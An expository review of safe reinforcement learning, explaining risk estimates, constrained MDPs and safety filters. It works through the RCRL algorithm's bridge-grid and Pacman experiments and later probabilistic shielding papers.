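# Combining a risk estimate with model-free reinforcement learning

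## What does it mean for a learning agent to respect a safety belief?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and earns a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, the agent comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. A model-free agent does this without learning or using a model of how its surroundings respond. This approach works even when nobody can write down such a model, but the agent finds out what is dangerous by doing it. Several lines of research try to fix this with a risk estimate, a number for how likely or how severe future harm is if the agent takes a given action in a given state. A safety belief is a risk estimate together with the agent's uncertainty about it. An agent respects its safety belief when, while it is still learning from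 reward, the belief limits which actions it can take or changes the value it assigns to them.

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) shows how often an agent can enter unsafe states when it learns without a safety device. A simulated robot starts in the corner of a 20 × 20 grid and has to go through a narrow passage beside unsafe cells to reach the goal. Each move goes in the intended direction 96% of the time; otherwise the robot slips in another direction. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one attempt), while entering an unsafe cell ends it with no reward. The shortest crossing takes 22 steps. The researchers first ran Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, without any safety device. It hardly ever crossed in the first 500 episodes, so they gave it 1,500. On average over ten runs, the robot entered an unsafe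 cell 990.5 times and crossed 414.6 times, and only about half the runs settled on a near-optimal route.

Most of those falls happened because the agent cannot at first tell the drop from the deck. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable. The proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy also assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which on the bridge means repeatedly stepping off the edge from every cell along it. In a simulator, a fall only means a restart. The assumption is unacceptable for an expensive robot or one that works next to people, but an agent that drops it may never explore its whole world. Mitta and colleagues openly accept this limitation.

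### The basic vocabulary

The bridge is an instance of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical frame for such problems. It consists of a set of states (here the 400 cells), a set of actions (right, up, left, down, stay), the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action alone, whatever path led there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The return adds up future rewards and shrinks each one by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

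$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first. In the bridge experiment, $\gamma$ was 0.9, so a reward of 1 at the end of a perfect crossing was worth about 0.1 at the start.

Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after every step:

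$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \mu \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The learning rate $\mu$ sets the size of the correction. The value target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The method is model-free because the formula does not use the transition probabilities.

The formula also explains why the bridge is so hard. If every entry starts at zero and only the goal pays, a fall and a harmless step produce the same correction, namely none. After the first crossing, value seeps back from the goal cell by cell, and only then does a fall register as a loss. (How far this applies to the 990.5 falls is a little unclear, because the paper's table of results labels the baseline as Q-learning "with penalty", while its text gives unsafe cells a reward of zero.)

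A table works for 400 cells but not for a humanoid robot, so researchers use neural networks for the robot. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that raises expected return. They can handle continuous actions such as joint torques because they don't have to search all actions for the best one, but their estimates of that direction are noisy. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise with a learned value function. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the value function, which estimates how good the actor's choices are. A safety critic is a critic trained on harm instead of reward.

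The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also sorts algorithms by whose actions they can learn from. On-policy methods need actions that the current policy chose, while off-policy methods such as Q-learning can use actions from any source, including older versions of the policy or a human demonstrator. Off-policy methods can therefore keep past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from each one many times.

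That distinction affects safety. In a textbook exercise, an agent walks beside a cliff and picks a random action one time in ten. Q-learning estimates the value of the best path as if the random steps did not exist. That path runs along the edge, so the random steps repeatedly send the agent over. SARSA, a related on-policy method, includes the random steps in its estimates and learns a longer path away from the edge. The same problem applies to risk estimates, because the probability of harm after an action depends on which policy chooses the later steps.

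### Chance and ignorance

The outcome of a step on the bridge is uncertain for two reasons. The first is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty: the ground gives the robot a 4% probability of slipping, however often it walks there. The second is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, because the agent does not know that the probability is 4%. This uncertainty shrinks with experience.

An agent can have the same expected slip rate in two situations but very different probabilities that the true rate is high. Suppose it starts out treating every possible slip rate as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule, which for yes-or-no outcomes amounts to counting. Its expected slip rate is 5% both after 18 steps without a slip and after 998 steps with 49 slips. But the probability that the true rate exceeds 10% is 13.5% in the first case and practically zero in the second.

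An agent that considers only the expected risk treats these two situations alike. Mitta and colleagues object that such an agent may prefer an action with a slightly lower expected risk even when it knows almost nothing about that action. Their algorithm, RCRL (Risk-aware Cautious RL), therefore computes a variance along with the expected risk. A safety belief needs both, because an agent that only avoids the unfamiliar will repeat familiar actions that have often proved dangerous. Such an agent also cannot distinguish an action that deserves a careful test from one that will stay dangerous however much data it collects.

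### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "safe" for quite different guarantees. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on expected, probabilistic and state-wise quantities, and these differences matter when comparing results.

The most common promise is a budget on expected cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. A constrained Markov decision process adds to the reward a cost $c(s,a)$, for example 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and asks for the policy that solves

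$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return and $d$ is the budget. The budget can be generous. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on hard constraints, gives 25 as the usual figure in the benchmark suite Safety Gymnasium. Leaving the discount aside, a policy that costs 20 in every single episode meets that budget. So does one that costs nothing in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth.

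A bound on the probability of failure rules out such surprises. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in \bar{\mathcal{C}} \text{ for all } t = 0,\dots,T\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{C}}$ is the set of safe states, $T$ the length of the episode and $\delta$ the probability of failure that the designer will tolerate. They stress that this is not equivalent to a cost budget, although a suitable cost can imply it. The reason is simple enough. If the cost counts unsafe steps without discounting, the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of them, so a budget of $\delta$ on the count guarantees the bound. The reverse fails, because a rare failure may last for many steps and run up a large count.

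The strictest promise is no failure at any step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, since exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. *SB-TRPO* makes this promise by setting the budget to zero. If costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero rules out any violation. The paper argues that positive budgets confuse the statement of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. That seems right for torque limits. On the slippery bridge, however, the demand may be impossible to meet while still reaching the goal. In an earlier version of the example, *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal only by crossing a bridge with a high risk of slipping. If every crossing carries some risk, the robot can avoid all risk only by not crossing.

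### During training, or only afterwards?

Kushwaha and colleagues define the field's goal as satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment, but most methods fall short of this. Algorithms that write a cost budget into the objective still let the agent try any action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) observe in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such methods can be unsafe during training, especially early on, and that they usually reach a safer policy later, but without a formal guarantee. Mestres and colleagues criticize the best-known constrained algorithms for the same reason. *SB-TRPO* is strict about zero cost, but only for the final policy, and it assumes that training happens where violations do no harm.

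A bound on failure probability can hold throughout training, with qualifications. Mestres and colleagues estimate the constraint and its gradient from trial episodes and use these estimates to restrict each policy update. They prove that if the initial policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy violates the constraint by more than a margin. This margin is the bias of the estimates plus a sampling error that vanishes as the number of trial episodes grows. The confidence drops linearly with the number of updates, and they acknowledge that their experiments on real robots break some of the theorem's assumptions. Even a perfect guarantee of this type only limits each policy's failure rate, so a 1% failure probability per episode still means about ten failures in a thousand training episodes.

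To rule out any failure during training, Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers every safety-relevant behaviour of the system and accounts for both randomness and incomplete knowledge. Their methods do not apply where no such model exists. The reward learner may still be model-free, but the safety mechanism depends on the model.

### Where a risk estimate can act

Training runs in a loop. The task policy, the part of the agent that learns from reward, proposes an action. The environment receives an action and returns a reward and a new state. The algorithm stores the transition and updates its values and policy from stored or recent transitions. A risk estimate can affect this loop at four points.

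One way to respect a safety belief is to filter the agent's actions. A safety filter compares the estimated risk of each proposed action with a threshold and changes the action if the risk is too high. This change, called an override, makes the executed action differ from the proposed one. The replacement may come from a fallback policy, whose only purpose is to avoid harm.

A safety belief can change the reward. Kushwaha and colleagues write the penalised reward as $r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost. Lagrangian methods adjust $\lambda$ automatically, raising it when the policy exceeds its cost budget and lowering it when the policy stays under. If a risk estimate replaces the observed cost, the agent can be penalised for danger before any harm has occurred.

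The risk estimate can act on the objective or the value target. The recorded reward stays unchanged, and the algorithm either subtracts estimated risk when it updates the policy or leaves risky actions out of the maximum in the Q-learning target. This helps in off-policy algorithms because a penalty in the objective can use the latest estimate, whereas a penalty stored in the replay buffer with the reward reflects the agent's estimate when it was stored.

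A safety belief can also affect what the algorithm stores. After an override, the replay buffer may record the proposed action, the executed action, or both. If it pairs a dangerous proposed action with the harmless outcome of the action that replaced it, the task policy learns that the proposed action was fine.

Most methods add either a filter or a penalty to this loop, though a designer can use both. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a 2015 survey by García and Fernández already separated approaches that modify the exploration from approaches that modify the optimisation criterion. A filter intervenes before an action takes effect, so it can in principle prevent even the first fall. A penalty leaves every action available and makes the bad ones unattractive over time. Mestres and colleagues point out that keeping the combined system safe with a filter does not solve the problem of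 finding the best policy under a safety constraint.

A filter can prevent the first fall only if its risk estimate includes information that did not come from falling. On the bridge, Mitta and colleagues let the robot see which cells within two steps are unsafe. Other methods start from a model, a cautious prior or demonstrations. Without any such information, the robot has to learn about the drop by falling, as it did with plain Q-learning.

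### Early history

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) is a clear precursor of the penalty route. It defines risk as the probability that a policy ends up in an error state, whereas most earlier work dealt with the variance of the return or its worst outcomes. Geibel and Wysotzki showed that this probability is a value function. If the agent receives a second, undiscounted signal that is 1 when an episode ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, the expected sum of that signal equals the risk. Because the first failure ends the episode, the cost budget here is also a limit on the failure probability. A variant of Q-learning can therefore estimate risk from experience, without a model.

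They gave two reasons for not simply attaching a large negative reward to the error states. The resulting policy will tend to avoid errors, but nobody can tell from it how probable an error remains. They also found it inappropriate, for a chemical plant that might explode, to measure the explosion in the same units as the yield. Their algorithm keeps value and risk separate and maximises a weighted combination, $\xi V^\pi - \rho^\pi$, where $\rho^\pi$ is the risk. It starts at $\xi = 0$, which gives the policy of least risk, and raises $\xi$ step by step until the risk in some state crosses the threshold.

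The first experiment used a 6 × 6 grid with error cells along two edges, a 21% chance of moving in the wrong direction and a risk threshold of 0.13. The least risky policy had an average value of 0.442. The policy that ignored risk reached 0.46, but it put two more cells over the threshold. The algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$ with a policy between these two and no additional cell over the threshold. Limiting risk therefore reduced the average value by at most about 4% in this example. A second experiment controlled a simulated feed tank whose level and concentrations had to stay within bounds with a set probability. The threshold applied to the learned policy, though. During learning, the agent still found out about danger by entering error states, because the risk signal stays at zero until an episode ends in one.

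García and Fernández addressed that problem with an early form of the filter. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, starts with demonstrations from a safe but mediocre baseline controller and stores them as state-action pairs. It explores by adding small random disturbances to the stored actions. Its crude risk function returns 0 if the current state lies within a set distance of a stored one, and 1 otherwise. When the function returns 1, the baseline controller takes over as the fallback policy and steers back to known states. García and Fernández applied the algorithm to car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and the management of a simulated company.

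This risk function measures only the agent's ignorance, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki measured the chance of reaching an error state and did not track how certain that estimate was. The method works as long as the familiar region contains no error states, which García and Fernández assume, and someone can supply a safe initial controller. Mitta and colleagues also object that it relies on neighbouring states being about equally safe. This does not hold on a bridge, where the last safe cell is next to the drop.

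## How does the combination work when the agent can count what happens?

On the slippery bridge, the robot visits the same 400 cells repeatedly, so it can count where each action in each cell has taken it. RCRL turns these counts into a safety belief, which it uses to limit what a Q-learner may do. The idea first appeared in a 2022 workshop paper, *Risk-aware Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Cautious Exploration*, and Mitta and colleagues published the full version at the AAAI conference in 2024. They describe the agent as an optimistic learner, which runs ordinary Q-learning and pursues only reward, and a pessimistic learner, which estimates risk and determines which actions the optimistic learner may choose from. Only the reward side is model-free, because the risk side learns transition probabilities, which are a model of the surroundings. The Q-learner never uses them to plan.

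### A belief built from counts

For every state and action, the pessimistic learner keeps a Dirichlet distribution. This is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one, so it can express how plausible each set of transition probabilities is. It has one parameter $\alpha_j$ for each possible next state $j$, and these parameters behave like counts. When the robot takes an action and lands in state $k$, Bayes' rule adds one to $\alpha_k$ and leaves the other parameters alone. The starting values, called the prior, have the same effect as outcomes that the agent had already seen before training began. Writing $\alpha_0$ for the sum of the parameters, the mean and variance of the believed probability $p_j$ are

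$$\mathbb{E}[p_j] = \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[p_j] = \frac{\alpha_j(\alpha_0-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}$$

The mean is the share of the counts that fell on $j$. The variance is roughly inversely proportional to the total count. The earlier example of the uncertain slip rate, which counts slips and non-slips, is the special case with two outcomes.

Each state-action pair has its own independent Dirichlet distribution, so what the robot learns about slipping in one cell does not affect its belief about the next. This makes the method general, but it wastes data on a bridge where the slip rate is 4% everywhere.

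Mitta and colleagues tried three priors. The uniform prior gives every outcome a count of 1. The weak prior gives the intended move a count of 12 and every other outcome 1. The strong prior raises the intended move's count to 96, which makes the expected probabilities exactly right when there are five possible outcomes. Even the uniform prior contains some knowledge, although they call it completely uninformative. They report that the weak prior puts the chance of slipping into any one neighbouring cell at 6.25%, or 1 in 16, which implies that the counts cover only five of the 400 cells. The agent therefore knows the layout of the grid from the start and lacks only the probabilities.

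### From transition probabilities to risk

The algorithm looks $m$ steps ahead, where $m$ must not exceed the distance at which the robot can recognise unsafe cells (two steps on the bridge), and works backwards from the end of that horizon. An unsafe cell always has risk 1. For a safe cell, the calculation is

$$\bar\rho_0(s) = 0, \qquad \bar\rho_{n+1}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \bar p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar\rho_n(s'), \qquad \bar\rho_n(s) = \min_a \bar\rho_n(s,a)$$

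where $\bar p$ is the mean of the believed transition probability. With no steps left, only a robot that is already in an unsafe cell has come to harm. With one step left, the risk of an action is the probability that it leads straight into an unsafe cell. With two steps left, the algorithm averages the one-step risks of all the cells that the action might lead to, assuming that the robot picks the safest action in each.

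Suppose the robot is two cells from a straight edge and moves one cell towards it. Under the strong prior, it arrives next to the edge with probability 0.96. Even the safest action there has a 1% chance of making it slip over the edge, so the two-step risk is 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096.

How dangerous an action is depends on what the agent does afterwards, which in turn depends on how dangerous the agent thinks its actions are. The minimum in the formula removes this circularity by assuming that the agent will take the safest known actions from then on. Mitta and colleagues also defend this assumption with the example of someone learning to fly a remote-controlled helicopter, who lifts off slightly, lands, and tries a little more the next time. Such a learner needs to know how likely a crash is if they retreat to safety after every small risk.

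The RCRL agent does not have to retreat after a permitted action, though. It may instead choose another permitted action with a higher Q-value and a higher risk. The estimate is the risk of an agent that becomes as cautious as possible right after the current step, so the actual agent's risk can be higher.

### A bound that includes ignorance

Besides the mean risk, RCRL computes a variance, so that the filter can also take the agent's ignorance into account. Since the risk is a sum of products of transition probabilities, it is a polynomial $g$ in those probabilities, and its exact variance is awkward to compute. The algorithm uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces $g$ near the current means by a linear function with the same slopes. The variance of a linear function follows directly from the covariances of its inputs:

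$$\bar V = \sum_{(s,b)} \sum_{j,k} \frac{\partial g}{\partial p_{j}}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_{k}}\;\mathrm{Cov}[p_{j},p_{k}]$$

The outer sum runs over state-action pairs, and $p_j$ and $p_k$ are the agent's believed probabilities of two next states for that pair. The derivative measures how strongly the risk depends on a transition, and the covariance measures how uncertain the agent is about that transition. Even great uncertainty about a move adds nothing to $\bar V$ if the move cannot lead to danger within the horizon.

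Cantelli's inequality then turns the mean and the variance into an upper limit. For any random quantity with variance $V$, the probability that it exceeds its mean by no more than $\lambda$ is at least $\lambda^2/(V+\lambda^2)$. Setting this expression equal to a required confidence $C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the bound that RCRL uses:

$$\Phi = \bar\rho_m(s,a) + \sqrt{\frac{\bar V \, C}{1-C}}$$

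The bound is the mean plus three standard deviations at $C = 0.9$, and the mean plus one standard deviation at $C = 0.5$. The inequality holds for any distribution, so the algorithm does not have to assume that beliefs about risk follow a bell curve.

The simplest case is a robot beside a single unsafe cell, with five possible outcomes for its next action and a horizon of one step. One of the five outcomes is the unsafe cell, and it is not the intended one. Under the uniform prior, the counts add up to 5, so the mean risk is 1/5. The variance is 4/150, the standard deviation is about 0.163, and three of those on top of the mean give a bound of 0.69. The same calculation for all three priors gives:

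| Prior (intended outcome : each other outcome) | Mean risk | Bound at $C=0.9$ | Threshold 0.33 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | blocked | blocked |
| 12 : 1 | 0.0625 | 0.239 | passes | blocked |
| 96 : 1 | 0.01 | 0.040 | passes | blocked |

Under the uniform prior, the mean risk is below the threshold of 0.33 but the bound is above it, so the action is blocked only because the agent is too uncertain about the risk. Seven harmless tries in a row would bring the bound below the threshold, to 0.31. The threshold of 0.01 is much harder to meet. Even under the strong prior, whose mean risk is exactly 0.01, the action is blocked because the agent cannot be 90% sure that the true risk is no higher.

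Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance, so its bound can be higher than necessary. In this one-step case, the exact 90% limits of the three beliefs are about 0.44, 0.14 and 0.023. The bound is between 1.5 and 1.8 times as high, so it errs on the side of caution.

### The learning loop

At each step, the agent computes $\Phi$ for every available action and keeps those for which $\Phi$ is at most the threshold $\Phi_{\max}$. If no action passes, the agent enters what Mitta and colleagues call safety mode and keeps only the action or actions with the lowest mean risk. Safety mode doesn't use the variance, so the agent may well pick an action with an uncertain risk estimate over a better-known one whose mean risk is slightly higher.

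From the remaining set $A_{\text{safe}}$, the agent draws an action at random, with a preference for high Q-values:

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\mathcal{T}}}{\sum_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}} e^{Q(s,b)/\mathcal{T}}}$$

The temperature $\mathcal{T}$ sets how strongly the agent prefers actions with higher Q-values. At a high temperature it chooses almost uniformly among the allowed actions, and at a low one it almost always takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value. Because the filter removes blocked actions before the agent chooses, the agent never has to replace a rejected choice. After executing the action, the agent adds one to the count of the transition it has just seen and updates the Q-value in the usual way. The update still takes the maximum over all actions, including blocked ones.

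The required confidence is a function $C(n)$ of the number of times $n$ that the agent has visited the current state. It starts below 1 and falls towards 0 as $n$ grows, so the agent at first takes only actions it is almost sure about and later also takes actions it is less sure about. Without some relaxation, the agent might never try the actions it needs for a good route. In the limit, the variance term disappears and the filter compares only the mean risk with the threshold.

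Because $n$ counts visits to the state and not tries of the action, the agent's caution towards an action can fade without any new evidence about it. With the uniform prior and a threshold of 0.33, a robot beside the unsafe cell can take an action it has never tried as soon as $C$ falls below about 0.39. But if the mean risk of an untried action is above the threshold, the action stays blocked however often the robot visits the state, and this combination of prior and threshold performed worst in the experiments. How fast $C(n)$ declines matters a great deal, yet the paper's list of fixed settings for the bridge does not include $C(n)$.

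### Results on the bridge

Mitta and colleagues ran ten agents in each setting, with a horizon of two steps and at most 400 steps per episode. The robot had the five actions described earlier in one version of the task and nine in the other, which added diagonal moves. They planned 500 episodes per run and extended this to 1,500 where the agents had not found a near-optimal route. The table gives averages per agent.

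| Prior | Threshold | Episodes | Five actions: failures | Five actions: crossings | Nine actions: failures | Nine actions: crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 | 173.4 | 299.1 |
| Uniform | 0.01 | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 | 523.2 | 348.9 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 500 | 32.1 | 424.3 | 38.9 | 444.7 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 | 14.5 | 17.6 |
| Strong | 0.01 | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 | 15.4 | 391.7 |
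| Strong | 0.0033 | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 | 2.2 | 430.0 |
| Q-learning, no filter | none | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 | 1,119.2 | 367.9 |

With five actions, the Q-learner failed in 66% of its episodes. The better RCRL settings failed in 0.1% to 11% of theirs, and they crossed the bridge about as often in 500 episodes as the Q-learner did in 1,500. The best setting averaged 0.5 failures per agent, or five failures in 5,000 episodes across ten agents.

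The filtered agents also learned faster. Four of the RCRL settings reached near-optimal behaviour within 150 to 300 episodes in all ten runs, whereas Q-learning took between 300 and 1,500 episodes and sometimes never reached it. Mitta and colleagues attribute this to the rule that a failure ends the episode. An agent that avoids the unsafe cells can continue long enough to reach the reward on the far side. The advantage probably depends on that rule, and on a task in which danger is close to the start and the only reward is far beyond it.

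Two of the settings in the table performed badly. With the uniform prior and the strict threshold, the robot failed in 28% of episodes with five actions, crossed fewer than 30 times in the first 500 episodes, and in over half the runs had not settled on a good route after 1,500. It seemed to converge even more slowly than Q-learning. The weak prior with the strict threshold had been the safest setting with five actions, but with nine the robot crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes. In about 468 episodes, it neither fell nor arrived before using up its 400 steps. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the threshold was too low for this version of the task. Raising it to 0.33 increased crossings from 17.6 to 444.7 and failures from 14.5 to 38.9.

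The comparison with Q-learning somewhat overstates RCRL's advantage. The RCRL agents could see unsafe cells two steps away and knew which cells an action could reach. The Q-learner had neither kind of information and could find the edge only by falling off. The gap between 990.5 and 0.5 therefore reflects both the algorithm and the extra information. A fairer test would have given the same information to another safe-learning method, but unfiltered Q-learning was the only baseline. Mitta and colleagues expect similar gains over other methods but did not test this.

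### Why the accurate belief was less safe

With five actions and a threshold of 0.01, agents with the strong prior failed 14.4 times and agents with the weak prior failed 0.5 times. This seems surprising, because the strong prior is correct, while the weak prior gives the robot a 25% chance of slipping when the real figure is 4%.

This happens because the strong prior lets the robot go closer to the edge than the weak prior does. The two-step risk of moving next to the edge was 0.0096 under the strong prior, just under the threshold. Under the weak prior, the same move has a risk of 0.75 × 0.0625, or about 0.047, which is far above it. So the agent with the strong prior, whose belief is correct, may walk along the edge once the required confidence has fallen almost to zero. The agent with the weak prior overestimates the risk and stays one cell further away. The maps of visited cells show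 that agents with the strong prior regularly used a cell next to an unsafe one, while agents with the weak prior moved one cell further to the right before turning up towards the bridge.

The agents with the accurate belief took risks that the designers had allowed. When Mitta and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.0033, the move next to the edge no longer met it, and failures dropped to 1.1. These agents also crossed more often than those with the weak prior (421.3 times against 384.6) and learned faster than in any other setting. Accurate knowledge therefore helped, but only with a lower threshold. In practice, the same 1% threshold is much stricter when the prior is pessimistic.

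The experiment does not test a prior that understates the slip rate, which is the more worrying case. With five actions, all three priors either match the true slip rate or overstate it, so any error in the initial belief is towards caution. A prior that treated an icy bridge as dry would understate the risk of every move near the edge, and the filter would let the robot walk there until it had slipped often enough to correct the counts.

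### How the uninformed agent froze

The uniform prior failed at the strict threshold for a different reason. When the robot first arrives beside an unsafe cell, all actions look equally risky. In the one-step version of the example, each has an estimated risk of 20%, far above the 1% threshold, so the agent goes into safety mode. Since all actions tie for the lowest risk, it picks one at random. Suppose it picks "stay" and the robot stays where it is.

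The count for that harmless outcome rises from 1 to 2, and the mean risk of "stay" drops from 1/5 to 1/6, while every other action remains at 1/5. "Stay" is now the safest action, so the agent chooses it again, and each harmless repetition widens the gap. After 95 harmless repetitions, the mean risk of staying has fallen to 1%, which is low enough to pass the threshold once the confidence requirement has faded. But "stay" is then the only action on the list, so the agent still doesn't try anything else.

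This is why the robot visited one cell far more often than any other in one run that Mitta and colleagues mapped. It stayed there until it slipped off, which takes 25 steps on average at a slip rate of 4%. Any harmless first choice can have the same effect. With a threshold of 0.33, the robot can eventually try the untried actions, because their mean risk is below the threshold and the confidence requirement falls far enough to allow them.

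Mitta and colleagues call this degenerate behaviour, specific to their algorithm, which occurs when the prior is uninformative and the threshold is too strict. They distinguish it from a more general effect, in which a strict threshold permanently rules out actions that may be optimal. They argue that in this second case the algorithm is working as intended. That is hard to object to when the blocked actions are dangerous, but if they only look dangerous because they are untried, the filter also stops the agent from gathering the evidence that could correct the wrong belief.

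### Pacman

The second experiment used a small version of the arcade game Pacman. The agent had to collect two pieces of food in a maze without being caught by a ghost. The ghost took the direction that brought it closest to the agent's next position in 90% of its moves and moved at random otherwise. The game has about 4,000 states, ten times as many as the bridge. The agent started from the uniform prior with a threshold of 0.33, could see three steps ahead, and used a risk horizon of either two or three steps. Training stopped once more than 75% of the episodes so far had been successful, or after 1,500 episodes.

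With a horizon of two, the agent reached that mark after 311 episodes and 77 failures. With a horizon of three, it needed 275 episodes and failed 68 times. Q-learning lost all 1,500 games.

The difference between the two horizons is weak evidence for looking further ahead, because there was only one agent per setting and the difference may be luck. The stopping rule also fixes the share of failures at just under a quarter in both cases, so the lower number of failures only reflects the shorter training. Mitta and colleagues add that the longer horizon may have helped only by acting like a lower threshold, since looking further ahead can only raise the risk estimates. The contrast with Q-learning is much too large to be luck, and it shows that the filter can help in a world where the danger moves, although the ghost still caught the agent in one in four games.

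### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's abstract describes the problem as keeping safety violations bounded at any point during learning. The theorem in the paper establishes something else. It says that

$$\frac{\bar\rho_m(s,a) - \rho_m(s,a)}{\sqrt{\bar V}} \;\to\; \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where $\rho_m$ is the true risk and $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ is the standard normal distribution. In words, the estimated risk approaches the true risk as data accumulate, and the estimated variance correctly describes the size of the remaining error. This is a useful property for a risk estimate, but it does not limit the number of falls along the way.

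The theorem also requires the agent to visit every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. The proof assumes that the agent has seen the same number $n$ of transitions from every pair, and lets $n$ go to infinity. RCRL is designed to prevent such visits when an action seems too risky. The estimates should still become accurate for actions that the filter often permits, but there is no such assurance for blocked actions. Their estimates can stay very wrong, as they do for the frozen agent.

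During training, the agent has to rely on the Cantelli bound, which depends on its prior and its counts. If the prior is badly wrong, the bound is worthless until the data outweigh it. The variance used in the bound is also an approximation, and it can be too low, which makes the agent underestimate the upper limit on its risk. For the move towards the edge under the uniform prior, the two-step risk is the product of two independent probabilities, each with mean 0.2 and variance 0.027. The Taylor expansion gives a variance of about 0.0021, while the exact value is about 0.0028. The expansion leaves out the product of the two variances, which matters most when the agent is most uncertain. The slack in Cantelli's inequality may well cover this gap, but the paper contains no proof that it always does.

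As $C(n)$ falls to 0, the formal guarantee disappears, because the inequality then shows only that the probability of staying below the bound is at least zero. Mitta and colleagues accept this loss to allow exploration. It matters little for an action with hundreds of observations, because the variance is tiny anyway. It is harder to justify for an action that the agent has never tried in a cell it has often visited.

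The threshold also applies to each decision separately. A robot that took a 1% risk on each of the 22 steps of a perfect crossing would fall in about 20% of its episodes without breaking the rule. In safety mode the threshold does not apply, because the agent takes the least risky action however risky that is.

Finally, the agent must be able to recognise hazards before it reaches them, because RCRL can learn how likely the agent is to slip into a hole but not that holes are bad. Mitta and colleagues consider such recognition realistic for a robot whose sensors detect nearby obstacles, and note that a probability of being unsafe could replace the yes-or-no label.

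### Work since 2025

Two papers from 2026 address these weaknesses in opposite ways. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) aim for a real guarantee. Their co-author Alessandro Abate was also the last author of the RCRL paper. "Shield" usually means a safety filter derived from a model of the environment. Their method extends *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which needs the exact transition probabilities, to work with probabilities estimated from data.

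For each state and action, the method uses a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a mean and a variance. The set is large enough to contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. The method then calculates risk backwards as RCRL does, but it uses the worst probabilities in the set instead of the means and has no short horizon. The agent receives a risk budget for the whole run instead of a threshold for each decision. With each action, it assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the worst-case average of these budgets must not exceed its remaining budget. For example, with a budget of 5% and two equally likely next states, it could assign 2% to one and 8% to the other. Each state must receive at least the lowest risk achievable from it.

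Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for the learned set of probabilities. The safety guarantee also holds in the real environment with the chosen confidence, during and after learning. Their experiments show that a shield based on single estimated probabilities can let the agent violate the safety requirement. RCRL may have the same problem, because it relies on single estimates once $C(n)$ has faded.

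The drawback is that the method needs transitions from earlier runs or a simulator, possibly a large number, and the shield does not protect the agent while they are collected. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such confidence sets, estimating a single probability to within one percentage point with 90% confidence takes about 15,000 tries of one action in one cell. On a bridge with a 1% chance of falling at each try, the agent would fall about 150 times from that cell.

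Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stay closer to RCRL. While a Q-learner explores, the algorithm counts transitions and recomputes the shield from the counts every 1,000 episodes. The method assumes that the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. RCRL relies on the same assumption, though its paper doesn't emphasize it. In the standard version, the shield allows an action if the worst-case probability of an accident over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action meets that limit, the agent may choose any action whose worst-case probability is within one percentage point of the lowest available.

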